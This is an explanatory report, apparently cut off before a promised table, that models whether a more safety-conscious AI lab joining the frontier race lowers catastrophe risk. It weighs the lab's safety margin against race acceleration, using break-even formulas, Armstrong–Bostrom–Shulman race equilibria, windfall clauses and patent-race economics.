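# When does a careful AI lab's safety margin outweigh the race acceleration it causes?

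## The question and a simple break-even formula

A careful entrant is a developer that joins the race to build advanced AI intending to take more safety precautions than its rivals. Its founders usually believe that AI more capable than human experts could bring an irreversible disaster, such as a loss of human control, and that somebody will build it anyway. If both beliefs are right, staying out only leaves the work to others. Sam Altman made roughly this case to Elon Musk in May 2015, the year they helped found OpenAI, in an email published in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, claims more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that builds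 AI carefully could leave the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist.

Amodei concedes in the same essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A new competitor with money and good researchers may lead everybody to develop advanced AI sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that this could be harmful because a race shortens the time left for alignment work (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and pulls resources away from safety research. Rivals under pressure from a new competitor may also drop precautions they would otherwise have kept.

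The entrant may replace a more dangerous winner, but it may also make every possible winner more dangerous. The second effect could be larger even if the entrant is far more careful than its rivals, in which case joining would leave the world worse off.

### Some terms

The catastrophe probability is the chance that building advanced AI ends in such a disaster. The hazard is the chance per month that catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, which converts into the catastrophe probability, P, through the formula P = 1 − e^(−H). In an example from the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the hazard stays at 1 percent a month. After 12 months, the cumulative hazard has reached 0.12, which means a catastrophe probability of about 11 percent.

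People can easily confuse cumulative hazard with the probability of catastrophe when they estimate the effect of a month of delay. A small cut in cumulative hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by the size of the cut times the probability of survival. If the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent, cutting cumulative hazard by 0.01 lowers that probability by only 0.6 percentage points.

Much of the danger in these models falls within the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates AI programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives an example in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. In the example, that probability would fall to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's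 risk and the government capped it. These numbers are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

A developer's win probability is the chance that its system decides the outcome. Developers also react to each other, and most of the models solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how AI teams might reach one. Each team cuts its precautions a little because the others have cut theirs, and this repeats until no team gains by cutting further. The resulting equilibrium can be very dangerous. How much the teams cut depends partly on enmity, which is how bad each team thinks a rival's safe success would be.

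### Building the formula

The formula below is this reference's own and is simpler than the published models. It shows the basic trade-off, which is useful to understand before reading those models.

Let R be the catastrophe probability if the entrant stays out. Entry brings advanced AI forward by a months across the industry, and each lost month adds v percentage points of risk. If a rival still wins, the risk is now R + av. If the entrant wins, the risk is lower by its safety margin of m points, so it comes to R + av − m. The entrant wins with probability w. Averaging over the two cases gives

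risk after entry = (1 − w)(R + av) + w(R + av − m) = R + av − wm

Entry leaves the overall risk no higher than before if wm is at least av. The break-even margin, the smallest that will do, is therefore

m = av / w

The acceleration does harm whichever lab wins, but the safety margin helps only if the careful lab wins. A careful lab with a small chance of winning therefore needs a very large margin to make up for even a modest speed-up.

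Suppose R is 40 percent, the entrant brings advanced AI forward by three months, each month adds 2 percentage points of risk, and the entrant has a 25 percent chance of winning. The acceleration raises the rivals' risk by 6 points, to 46 percent. The break-even margin is 6 divided by 0.25, or 24 points, so the entrant's own risk must be 22 percent or less, which is less than half the rivals' risk.

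If the win probability falls to 10 percent, the required margin becomes 60 points, which is more than the entire 46 percent risk, so no degree of care is enough. Even if a victory by the entrant were perfectly safe, the overall risk would be 90 percent of 46, or 41.4 percent, which is higher than the original 40 percent. With these numbers, an entrant needs at least a 13 percent chance of winning before its care can offset the acceleration.

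The table shows the highest risk the entrant's own system can carry for entry to break even, again with R at 40 percent and a month worth 2 points.

| Acceleration | Rivals' risk after entry | Entrant wins 10% of the time | Entrant wins 25% | Entrant wins 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42% | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| 3 months | 46% | impossible | 22% | 34% |
| 6 months | 52% | impossible | 4% | 28% |

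Both a and v are hard to pin down. The acceleration, a, is how much sooner advanced AI arrives, and a chatbot released three months early may move that date by much less than three months, or by more if it draws heavy investment into the field. The value of v need not even be positive. In Gan's model, a slower pace gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also means more months of living with systems that are already dangerous. If researchers learned nothing in that time, delay would only add risk, and an entrant that sped everyone up would reduce it. The case against careful entrants therefore assumes that people use the extra months well.

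The formula also treats w and m as separate numbers, and they probably are not. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Precautions cost speed. Imagine a lab that would win 40 percent of the time if it took no more care than its rivals, and that gives up 5 points of win probability for every 10 points of margin. With a margin of 10 points it wins 35 percent of the time, and wm is 3.5 points, too little to cover the 6-point cost in the example above. At 20 points it just breaks even. The best it can do is a margin of 40 points and a 20 percent chance of winning, which makes wm 8 points. If the same lab had started from a 30 percent chance, wm could never exceed 4.5 points, and neither more caution nor less would rescue the case for entry. (A more cautious lab may also accelerate the field less, which would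 help it.)

The forum essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* considers a related trade-off for a single lab. With two players, a lab should move money from safety to capabilities only if the proportional fall in its chance of a friendly AI is smaller than the proportional rise in its chance of winning multiplied by the proportion of value lost if the other side wins. For example, a lab that would lose a tenth of the value if its rival won should give up less than 1 percent of its safety for a 10 percent better chance of winning. This gives a lab a reason to stay careful once it is racing, but it doesn't settle whether the lab should join the race, because the rule leaves out how an extra competitor affects when everyone else develops AI.

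### What rivals do in response

Rivals may change their own behaviour when a careful lab arrives. Say they copy safety practices worth s points, and cut precautions worth c points because of the added pressure. Keep measuring m against the way the rivals would have behaved otherwise. The net change, s − c, then applies whenever a rival wins, and entry breaks even if

wm + (1 − w)(s − c) ≥ av

For a lab that is unlikely to win, the second term can be the bigger one. No amount of care could justify the lab with a 10 percent chance in the earlier example, but it passes with a margin of 24 points if it also makes its rivals 4 points safer on balance. If rivals copied everything, so that s equalled m and c were zero, the win probability would drop out and a margin of 6 points would be enough. Comparing the labs would then show no difference in safety, even though the entrant had caused the improvement.

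Competitive pressure has the opposite effect if it leads rivals to cut precautions, because the lab then needs a larger margin. The lab with a 25 percent chance and a 24-point margin exactly breaks even when rivals do not react. If rivals cut precautions worth 4 points, its entry raises the overall risk by 3 points. To offset that increase, the lab would need a 36-point margin, which means a risk of 10 percent instead of 22 percent.

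There are reasons to expect both responses. Amodei argues that other companies adopt published safety techniques and come under pressure to match responsible practices, and adds that this "Race to the Top" does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His argument therefore depends largely on s. On the side of c, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds in its model that spreading a fixed pool of industry resources over more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed, so an extra firm adds to the pressure merely by being there. But rivals in the model should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

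*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants took their opponent's last move into account and leaned more towards unsafe development when they were behind.

The clearest warning about c comes from a model of subsidies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that divide computing power between performance and safety, and computes the Nash equilibrium when one of them gets its computing power more cheaply. Helping a player that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often lowers overall safety, because the competitors cut corners to keep up and the careful player may not be able to put enough computing power into safety to compensate. A large enough subsidy reverses this, because the favoured player gets so far ahead that it no longer has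 to worry about speed. The parallel with a new lab is loose, since players in this model cannot enter or leave the race, and the paper checks its claims by computer at many parameter values but does not prove them. Even so, the result weakens the case for an entrant that is only modestly more cautious than its rivals.

### One dangerous system or several

So far, only the winner's risk counts. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly assume that the outcome depends on the safety level of the team that finishes first, and they treat a team that causes a disaster before anyone else finishes as the winner. The alternative is to assume that every developer at the frontier can cause a catastrophe, whoever ends up in the lead.

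Jensen and colleagues model both cases. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the overall chance of safety is the average of the players' individual chances, weighted by their probabilities of winning. If every player carries an independent risk, it is the product of those chances, regardless of who wins. For example, two incumbents might each carry a 30 percent risk and an entrant 10 percent, with all players equally likely to win. If entry causes no acceleration, the same entrant lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30 percent to about 23 percent under the first assumption, but raises it from 51 percent to about 56 percent under the second.

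Under the second assumption, an entrant with any hazard of its own raises the total unless it lowers its rivals' hazard by more. The AI Futures Project counts risk company by company, and it allows each of the three frontier companies in its example an average hazard of roughly 1 percent a month. Over 18 months, three companies at that rate produce a cumulative hazard of 0.54 and a catastrophe probability of about 42 percent. Adding a fourth company that is twice as careful, at half a percent a month, raises the probability to about 47 percent. To offset its own hazard, the fourth company would have to reduce the other three's from 1 percent a month to about 0.83. It might do this by spreading better safety methods, taking away business that pays for their research, or helping to bring about a rule that binds everyone, but winning the race would not achieve this reduction.

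The choice of assumption also affects whether it makes sense to back the more careful side. Jensen and colleagues find that if one player thinks safety is far easier than its competitor does, subsidising the competitor is the better choice when only the winner can cause a disaster, but that this result fails when every player carries an independent risk.

A forum post, *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, shows that the decision to race depends on whether developers share one risk of catastrophe or each add their own. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to speed up. If the first friendly AI gives its owner immediate control over all other AI development, the world faces a single risk however many developers race. A developer whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining, so it joins. If each racing developer instead adds a separate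 risk, joining makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose a developer values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and catastrophe at −1. If it understands that the risks are separate, it has reason to stay out once each one exceeds about 14 percent.

Other models fall in between. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, the eventual loser's safety also counts, and the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the hazard depends on how far the capability frontier is above a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. An entrant adds no danger if it stays behind the frontier and does not provoke a response from the leader. An entrant that advances the frontier raises the hazard for both firms, and that hazard persists during a pause until the threshold catches up. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger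 comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology, so stopping development immediately ends any further risk.

The winner-only assumption fits a world in which one system quickly decides the outcome. If several labs run systems of similar strength for a year and a half, it is hard to see why only the eventual winner's system could escape control, so adding up the labs' risks seems more accurate. Much of the intuitive appeal of having a careful team get there first comes from the winner-only assumption.

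### Measuring the margin

The margin m compares the entrant with whoever would have won in its place. In Altman's email, that was Google. With several labs at the frontier, it is harder to tell who would have won, and it may have been another careful lab.

Suppose two incumbents have equal chances of winning, one with a risk of 60 percent and the other with 20, so that the overall risk is 40 percent. An entrant with a risk of 25 percent takes a quarter of the total win probability and adds 6 points to the overall risk through acceleration. If it takes all of its win probability from the reckless lab, the overall risk falls by a net of almost 3 points. If it takes it all from the careful lab, the overall risk rises by more than 7. The second case is plausible because a lab with a reputation for caution may appeal most to staff and customers who would otherwise have chosen the next most cautious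 lab. The entrant may also hire away people who were restraining a less careful rival, an effect that should be counted in c.

An entrant is also likely to overestimate its own margin. Founders judge their own intentions by introspection but can judge their rivals' only from the outside. Selection adds to this bias. If ten groups would each have a true margin of 12 points but their guesses vary widely, the groups that guess 24 are the ones that found labs. In the example with a 25 percent win probability, a group that believes its margin is 24 points when it is 12 thinks it is breaking even while it adds 3 points to the probability of catastrophe. A related error appears in Jensen and colleagues' model, where some players wrongly believe that safety is cheap and so expect a small investment to protect them.

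A lab's safety margin at its founding also may not last until the end of the race. New labs usually start behind, and players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* were most inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind.

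## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race: teams, enmity and skill

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to estimate how far rivals cut their precautions when a new lab arrives, which the break-even formula requires. The danger in the model depends on how many teams compete, how much each minds losing, how much skill matters compared with cutting precautions, and what the teams know about each other.

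### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is x − s, and the highest score wins. (This s has nothing to do with the s for copied precautions in the earlier formula.)

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a team values a rival's success half as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1 it values a rival's success the same as a disaster.

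Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so going from no precautions to total safety offsets one unit of capability. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. If μ is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. A higher μ makes the race safer in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about μ, since it depends largely on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gives little advantage.

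### When no team knows its capability

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it an average payoff of s and losing gives it (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the expected gain is ε × es/μ. But the team would already have won 1/n of the time, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to cut further when the gain equals the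 cost:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Extra teams do harm because they make each team less likely to win. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning has much less to lose from making its own AI dangerous than a team with a one-in-two chance, but it gains just as much from a higher score.

With μ and enmity both at 1, adding a third team to a race between two lowers safety from a half to a third, so the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. With μ still at 1 but enmity at 0.5, two teams would be completely safe, and a third raises the risk from 0 to 33 percent. The newcomer is no more reckless than the others. In the break-even formula, the incumbents cut precautions worth 17 percentage points in the first case and 33 in the second, because they had more safety to lose in the second.

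### What happens when teams know more

Suppose each team learns its own capability but not its rivals'. The equilibrium is now

s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1

Weak teams skimp on safety because they have little other hope of winning. Strong teams can be careful and still expect to win, and the most capable team does win. If K = en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) when μ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

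If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then get a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s for letting the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With an enmity e of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 can be only 20 percent safe. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus a further (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is greater than e.

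The table applies these formulas to the entry of a third team, with μ at 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, three teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

Ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is weak enough to need a gamble, or that a rival is close behind. The difference between private and public information is clearer when skill matters more. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 4, the risk is zero if teams know nobody's capability, 8 percent if they know only their own, and 23 percent if they know everyone's. With private information, the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak, which is rare, whereas with public information the winner can be reckless whenever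 the top two teams are close, however good they are. At low enmity and low μ, private information is riskier than public information, as the 42 and 56 percent in the table show.

These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, and they vary it. Ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private information, but public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. When luck matters more, a team gains less by slightly reducing its precautions, so two evenly matched rivals have less reason to cut corners. Public information then has the advantage of showing weak teams that they have no realistic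 chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

For a new AI lab, the public-information case may be the most relevant now, since developers can test each other's released models. Suppose two incumbents have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with an enmity of 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so the risk is 60 percent. An entrant at 0.3 doesn't change the risk, but one at 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90 percent, even though it still loses. The entrant reduces the risk only if it takes the lead by more than 0.4. In this version of the model, the worst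 kind of entrant is a well-funded lab that gets close to the frontier without passing it.

### When more teams make the race safer

With private information, extra teams can reduce the danger if μ is high. Only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

With μ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams, 3.1 percent with three or four, 4.0 percent with five and 6.4 percent with six. It rises again after four because each extra competitor also makes every team less careful, and that effect eventually dominates. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, adding teams no longer lowers the risk. Going from two to five then raises it from 12 to 27 percent.

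An entrant could therefore defend joining the race on the grounds that it might be more skilled than the incumbents, even if it is no more cautious. But the benefit in this example is at most about 1.6 percentage points, and it requires a race in which cutting corners hardly helps.

### Adding a careful team

All teams in the 2013 model have the same preferences, so none is inherently more careful, and their safety levels differ only because their capabilities do. The calculations below are this report's own extension of the model. They use μ = 1 and assume that no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

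Start with two teams and hold the rival's safety fixed. The careful team adds a margin, m, so it wins only if its capability exceeds the rival's by more than m. That happens with probability (1 − m)²/2. The margin lowers the risk only when the careful team wins, so the risk removed is

m(1 − m)²/2

With a margin of 10 points, the team wins 40.5 percent of the time and removes about 4 points of risk. With 20 points, it wins 32 percent of the time and removes 6.4. The benefit peaks at 7.4 points when m is one third and the team wins 22 percent of the time. Beyond that, the benefit shrinks because the team wins too rarely. If each month of acceleration adds 2 points of risk, as in the earlier example, even the best margin offsets less than four months of acceleration.

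Whether the team would choose that margin depends on its enmity, e. If the rival is 50 percent safe, the careful team maximises its own payoff with a margin of (1 − e)/3. A team that does not care who succeeds (e = 0) chooses about 33 percentage points. At an enmity of 0.5 it chooses about 17, and at an enmity of 1 it takes no extra care. The founders' desire to be the ones who succeed therefore shrinks the margin that justified founding the lab.

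So far the rival's safety level has been held fixed. If the rival could see that the careful team was committed to its precautions, it would become more careful too. If both teams have an enmity of 1 and the careful team binds itself to a safety level of 83 percent, the rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose from a dangerous AI. Its best response is to raise its own safety from 50 to 71 percent. The overall risk then falls from 50 percent to about 24 percent, a much bigger improvement than the margin achieves alone, and the careful team's expected payoff also rises. But once the rival has raised its safety, the careful team would do better still by secretly dropping some of its precautions, so the rival needs a reason to believe the commitment.

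Those figures compare a careful team with an ordinary team in its place. A new entrant also turns a race between two into a race between three. Keep enmity at 1 and let the incumbents see the entrant's margin and respond to it. The entrant wins with probability (1 − m)³/3, and the incumbents share the remaining chance equally. At this enmity, each incumbent's best safety level equals its own chance of winning. Averaging over the three possible winners gives

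risk after entry = 1/2 + (1 − m)³(1 − 2m)/6

With no margin, the risk of disaster is the 67 percent from before. It falls to the original 50 percent only when m reaches 0.5, so the break-even margin is 50 points. At that margin, the incumbents are 48 percent safe, and the entrant is 98 percent safe but wins only about 4 percent of the time. Even a perfectly safe entrant would reduce the risk to less than a tenth of a percentage point below that of the two-team race. If the incumbents instead treated the entrant as an ordinary third team, no margin would be large enough to break even.

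This result is bad for careful entrants, even before counting any harm from acceleration. It also depends on the model's settings. An enmity of 1 gives the incumbents a strong incentive to cut corners, and with μ at 1, precautions greatly reduce a team's chance of winning. A lab with a large lead in skill could be careful and still win often.

### Sharing the winnings

Enmity may be easier to change than the number of teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a windfall clause to the public-information race. Under the clause, developers promise to give a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing the race is then less bad for a firm, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the losing firm values.

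Let τ be the share of the profits that firms pledge. Let d be how bad they think it is for the money to go to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A safe win is now worth 1 − τd instead of 1, and enmity falls from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

The leader can choose a safety level of Δ divided by this smaller number. The clause therefore makes an unsafe race safer whenever firms pledge something and value the donations at all (d < 1). If they pledge everything, enmity disappears and the leader chooses total safety.

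Firms may gain from such a pledge even though they give the money away. Bova and colleagues consider a case with two firms, μ at 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, the risk is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.578. If d is 0.4 and the firms pledge everything, a disaster cannot happen and each gets 0.6. By the same formulas, pledging half would reduce the risk to 15 percent but leave each firm with 0.575, slightly less than with no clause, so in this case firms have less reason to accept a half pledge than a full one.

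More dangerous races make the clause more attractive, since firms have more to gain from safety. Bova and colleagues find that additional competitors, higher enmity and a lower μ all increase the d that firms will tolerate. They also consider a late clause, which firms negotiate once they know who is ahead. Everyone can gain from a suitable late clause if d is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety level without the clause. For example, if the leader would be 60 percent safe and d is 0.4, a pledge of 53 percent is enough for total safety, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79. A leader that would be completely safe without the clause gains nothing by signing.

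A clause could also offset the harm from an extra team. In the no-information race with μ and enmity at 1, adding a third team raised the risk from 50 to 67 percent. Enmity would have to fall to two thirds to bring the risk back to 50 percent. If d is 0.4, a pledge of about 45 percent would lower enmity that far. A lab could therefore do more good by persuading its rivals to sign than by keeping its own safety margin.

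However, Bova and colleagues' clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner has to pay. They find that firms rarely want to leave an early clause after learning each other's capabilities, but that is little evidence of what a firm would do once it had won. As they acknowledge, a winner might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a more direct form of sharing, in which the loser receives part of the prize. Tan calculates the share that would make rivals wait as long as a planner who cared about both would want them to. If the AI is 80 percent likely to be safe, each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe and deployment costs 10, the loser must receive 40 percent. The required share rises towards half as the catastrophe gets worse, so a fixed pledge could prove too small.

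### How much depends on the assumptions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, and then the race is over. Real developers watch each other for years and can change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every date, from a complete pause to the maximum. At intermediate levels of hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms facing the same danger could end up doing either. A single-choice model cannot show how a new lab might move an industry between racing and pacing.

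In the 2013 model, a bigger gap always lets the leader be safer, but the effect may reverse when the race unfolds over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models such a race. In it, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, Emery-Xu and colleagues report, a larger gap raises the risk in this model. A careful lab with a long lead over a bitter rival might then be less reassuring than the formula Δ/e implies.

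The model also gives every team the same enmity, which leaves out one of the main ways a careful entrant could differ from its rivals. With public information, the enmity of the teams behind the leader limits how safe the leader can be. In the earlier example, an entrant with a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 1 cut the leader's safety from 40 to 10 percent. With an enmity of 0.25, the entrant would have no reason to undercut a leader that was 40 percent safe, and its arrival would do no harm. A lab that would rather lose to a safe rival than risk a disaster to win is a much less dangerous competitor, provided the leader knows this.

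But even at an enmity of zero, a careful lab may want to win because it thinks its own AI would be safer. Tan calls the extra value a developer sees in winning for this reason a "saviour premium". It equals the perceived difference in the probability of safety multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe. If that loss is 100 and a developer thinks its AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, winning is worth an extra 10. The developers most worried about catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to deploy early, and two rivals can each believe that their own AI is safer.

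Emery-Xu and colleagues find another pressure on careful competitors in a model where countries differ in how much they mind a disaster. A country that minds more takes fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing a careful one. A lab entering the race will therefore overestimate its safety margin if it counts the precautions it would take without this pressure.

How bad a disaster is compared with losing also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a disaster at −C, where C can be greater than 1. These payoffs correspond to an enmity of W/(1 + C) on the 2013 scale. A country that gets nothing from a safe loss (W = 1) and thinks a disaster is three times as bad as a win is good (C = 3) has an enmity of only 0.25. With μ at 1 and no information, even four such countries would choose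 total safety. The most alarming results in the 2013 model therefore occur only if developers think losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

The model also doesn't include when AI arrives. A third team makes the race riskier but does not explicitly bring AI forward, so any harm from acceleration comes on top of the 17 or 33 points above. Arguably, the model includes some acceleration implicitly. Bova and colleagues interpret capability as how quickly a firm could develop AI without precautions. On that interpretation, the winner should finish sooner with three teams than with two, because the average capability of the best team rises from two thirds of μ to three quarters, but the model gives no value to the lost time.

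Finally, the model assumes that each unit of safety always lowers a team's score by a full unit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a similar race to minimum safety, but on the explicit condition that alignment work slows capability growth. Some safety work may speed it up, for example by making a system follow instructions more reliably, which customers also want. In the two-team extension, a margin of 20 points that didn't slow the careful team would remove 10 points of risk instead of 6.4, and that team would still win half the time. Its rivals would also have a selfish reason to copy it. An entrant that finds ways to make AI safe with less loss of speed could therefore help much more than one that accepts a large handicap.

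## Adding a competitor: faster arrival and less money for safety

The 2013 model leaves out acceleration, which is central to an older economic literature on patent races, where several firms pursue one discovery and the first to make it takes the prize. In the simplest version, each firm has a constant chance of success per year, independent of the others, and the expected wait for the first success is one divided by the sum of their rates. Three labs with a rate of 1/12 a year each have a combined rate of 1/4, so the wait averages 4 years. A fourth lab shortens the average wait to 3 years, a fifth saves about 7 more months, and a sixth about 5.

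An entrant's rate also determines how often it wins. Let S be the incumbents' combined rate and h the entrant's. Then the acceleration is a = h/(S(S + h)) and the win probability is w = h/(S + h). Putting both into the break-even formula, m = av/w, gives

m = v/S

The break-even margin doesn't depend on the entrant's size, because a smaller lab is less likely to win but also speeds up the race less, in the same proportion. The margin equals the risk added by each lost month multiplied by the number of months people would have waited without the entrant. If the wait is 48 months and each lost month adds 2 percentage points of risk, the margin would have to be 96 points, which no lab could offer. If each lost month adds half a point, 24 points would be enough.

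### How hard the incumbents try

The calculation so far assumes that the incumbents carry on as before. Two classic papers on patent races reach opposite conclusions about how firms respond to additional rivals. Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, finds that each firm invests less, although the discovery still arrives sooner because there are more firms. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), reformulating Loury's model, find that each firm invests more.

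They differ because of when firms pay. Let V be the prize, r the discount rate, x a firm's spending, h(x) the success rate it buys, and S now the combined rate of that firm's rivals. Loury's firm pays everything at the start, and maximises

Vh(x)/(r + S + h(x)) − x

Lee and Wilde's firm pays x per year until somebody wins, and maximises

(Vh(x) − x)/(r + S + h(x))

In Loury's race, an extra rival makes the firm less likely to earn back the money it spends up front, so it spends less. In Lee and Wilde's race, the firm keeps paying until the race ends, and an extra rival also shortens the race. Staying in the race is then worth less, so the firm gives up less by spending more to end it quickly.

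AI developers pay for a data centre mostly up front, but pay salaries only while the work continues. If a fourth lab led every lab to work 10 percent more slowly, the wait in the example would be 3.3 years instead of 3, and if it led them all to work 10 percent faster, the wait would be 2.7 years.

### Why the acceleration may be smaller

Adding the rates overstates the entrant's effect, because it counts resources that others would have used anyway. If the supply of advanced chips is fixed for the next few years, the entrant's chips would otherwise have gone to somebody else. The entrant also hires researchers from existing labs, and some of its investors would have backed an incumbent.

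Suppose only a fraction f of the entrant's speed is new and the rest comes from the incumbents in proportion to their size. The break-even margin becomes fv/S. If f is a quarter, the fourth lab in the example brings AI forward by less than 4 months, and the required margin at 2 points a month falls from 96 points to 24. The value of f may matter more than the entrant's size. It probably rises over time, since a new lab's orders encourage chipmakers to expand and its success may attract new investors to the field.

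A constant success rate also exaggerates the role of luck. Suppose instead that each lab is equally likely to finish at any time between 3.5 and 5.5 years from now. The first of three labs then finishes after 4 years on average, and the first of four after 3.9 years, only about a month sooner. The entrant still wins a quarter of the time, so a margin of about 10 points is enough. This model may be more accurate than the patent race if progress depends mainly on computing power that arrives on a predictable schedule.

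Leaks have a similar effect. When one lab's discoveries soon reach the others, the labs tend to advance together, and a fourth lab counts less as a separate attempt. But leaks from the entrant also help the incumbents, which can add to the acceleration if the entrant finds things that nobody else would have found soon.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments, so fewer enter than would maximise their joint profits. In the same model, a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. An entrant that copies the incumbents' methods might therefore add little to the pace of research but still pressure everyone to release sooner.

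### Speed and safety from one budget

The patent-race models leave out safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more into safety makes the AGI it builds less dangerous but slows its arrival.

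A smaller model with the same ingredients shows how this works, although its formulas and numbers are not the paper's. Each of n labs has resources k and spends a share q of them on speed and the rest on safety. Its success rate is kq per year, and if it wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability q. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the losers. In a disaster, every lab loses L. The labs discount the future at a rate r.

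Let U be what a lab expects to get from the race as a whole. If all the labs choose the same q, then

U = [nkq/(r + nkq)] × [(1 − q)/n − qL]

The second bracket is the average lab's payoff when AGI arrives. That lab has a one-in-n chance of winning, and it suffers from a disaster no matter which lab causes it. The first bracket discounts this payoff for the time until AGI arrives.

Now suppose one lab moves a little more of its budget into speed. For each unit of speed it adds, it gains 1 − 2q(1 + L), after allowing for the extra danger of its own AI. But it also ends the race that much sooner, and so gives up U, the value of letting the race continue. The labs are in equilibrium when these are equal:

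1 − 2q(1 + L) = U

The table shows the result when different numbers of labs split a fixed pool of resources. If the labs spent the whole pool on speed, the success rate would be 1 a year. A disaster is as bad as a win is good (L = 1), and the discount rate is 10 percent.
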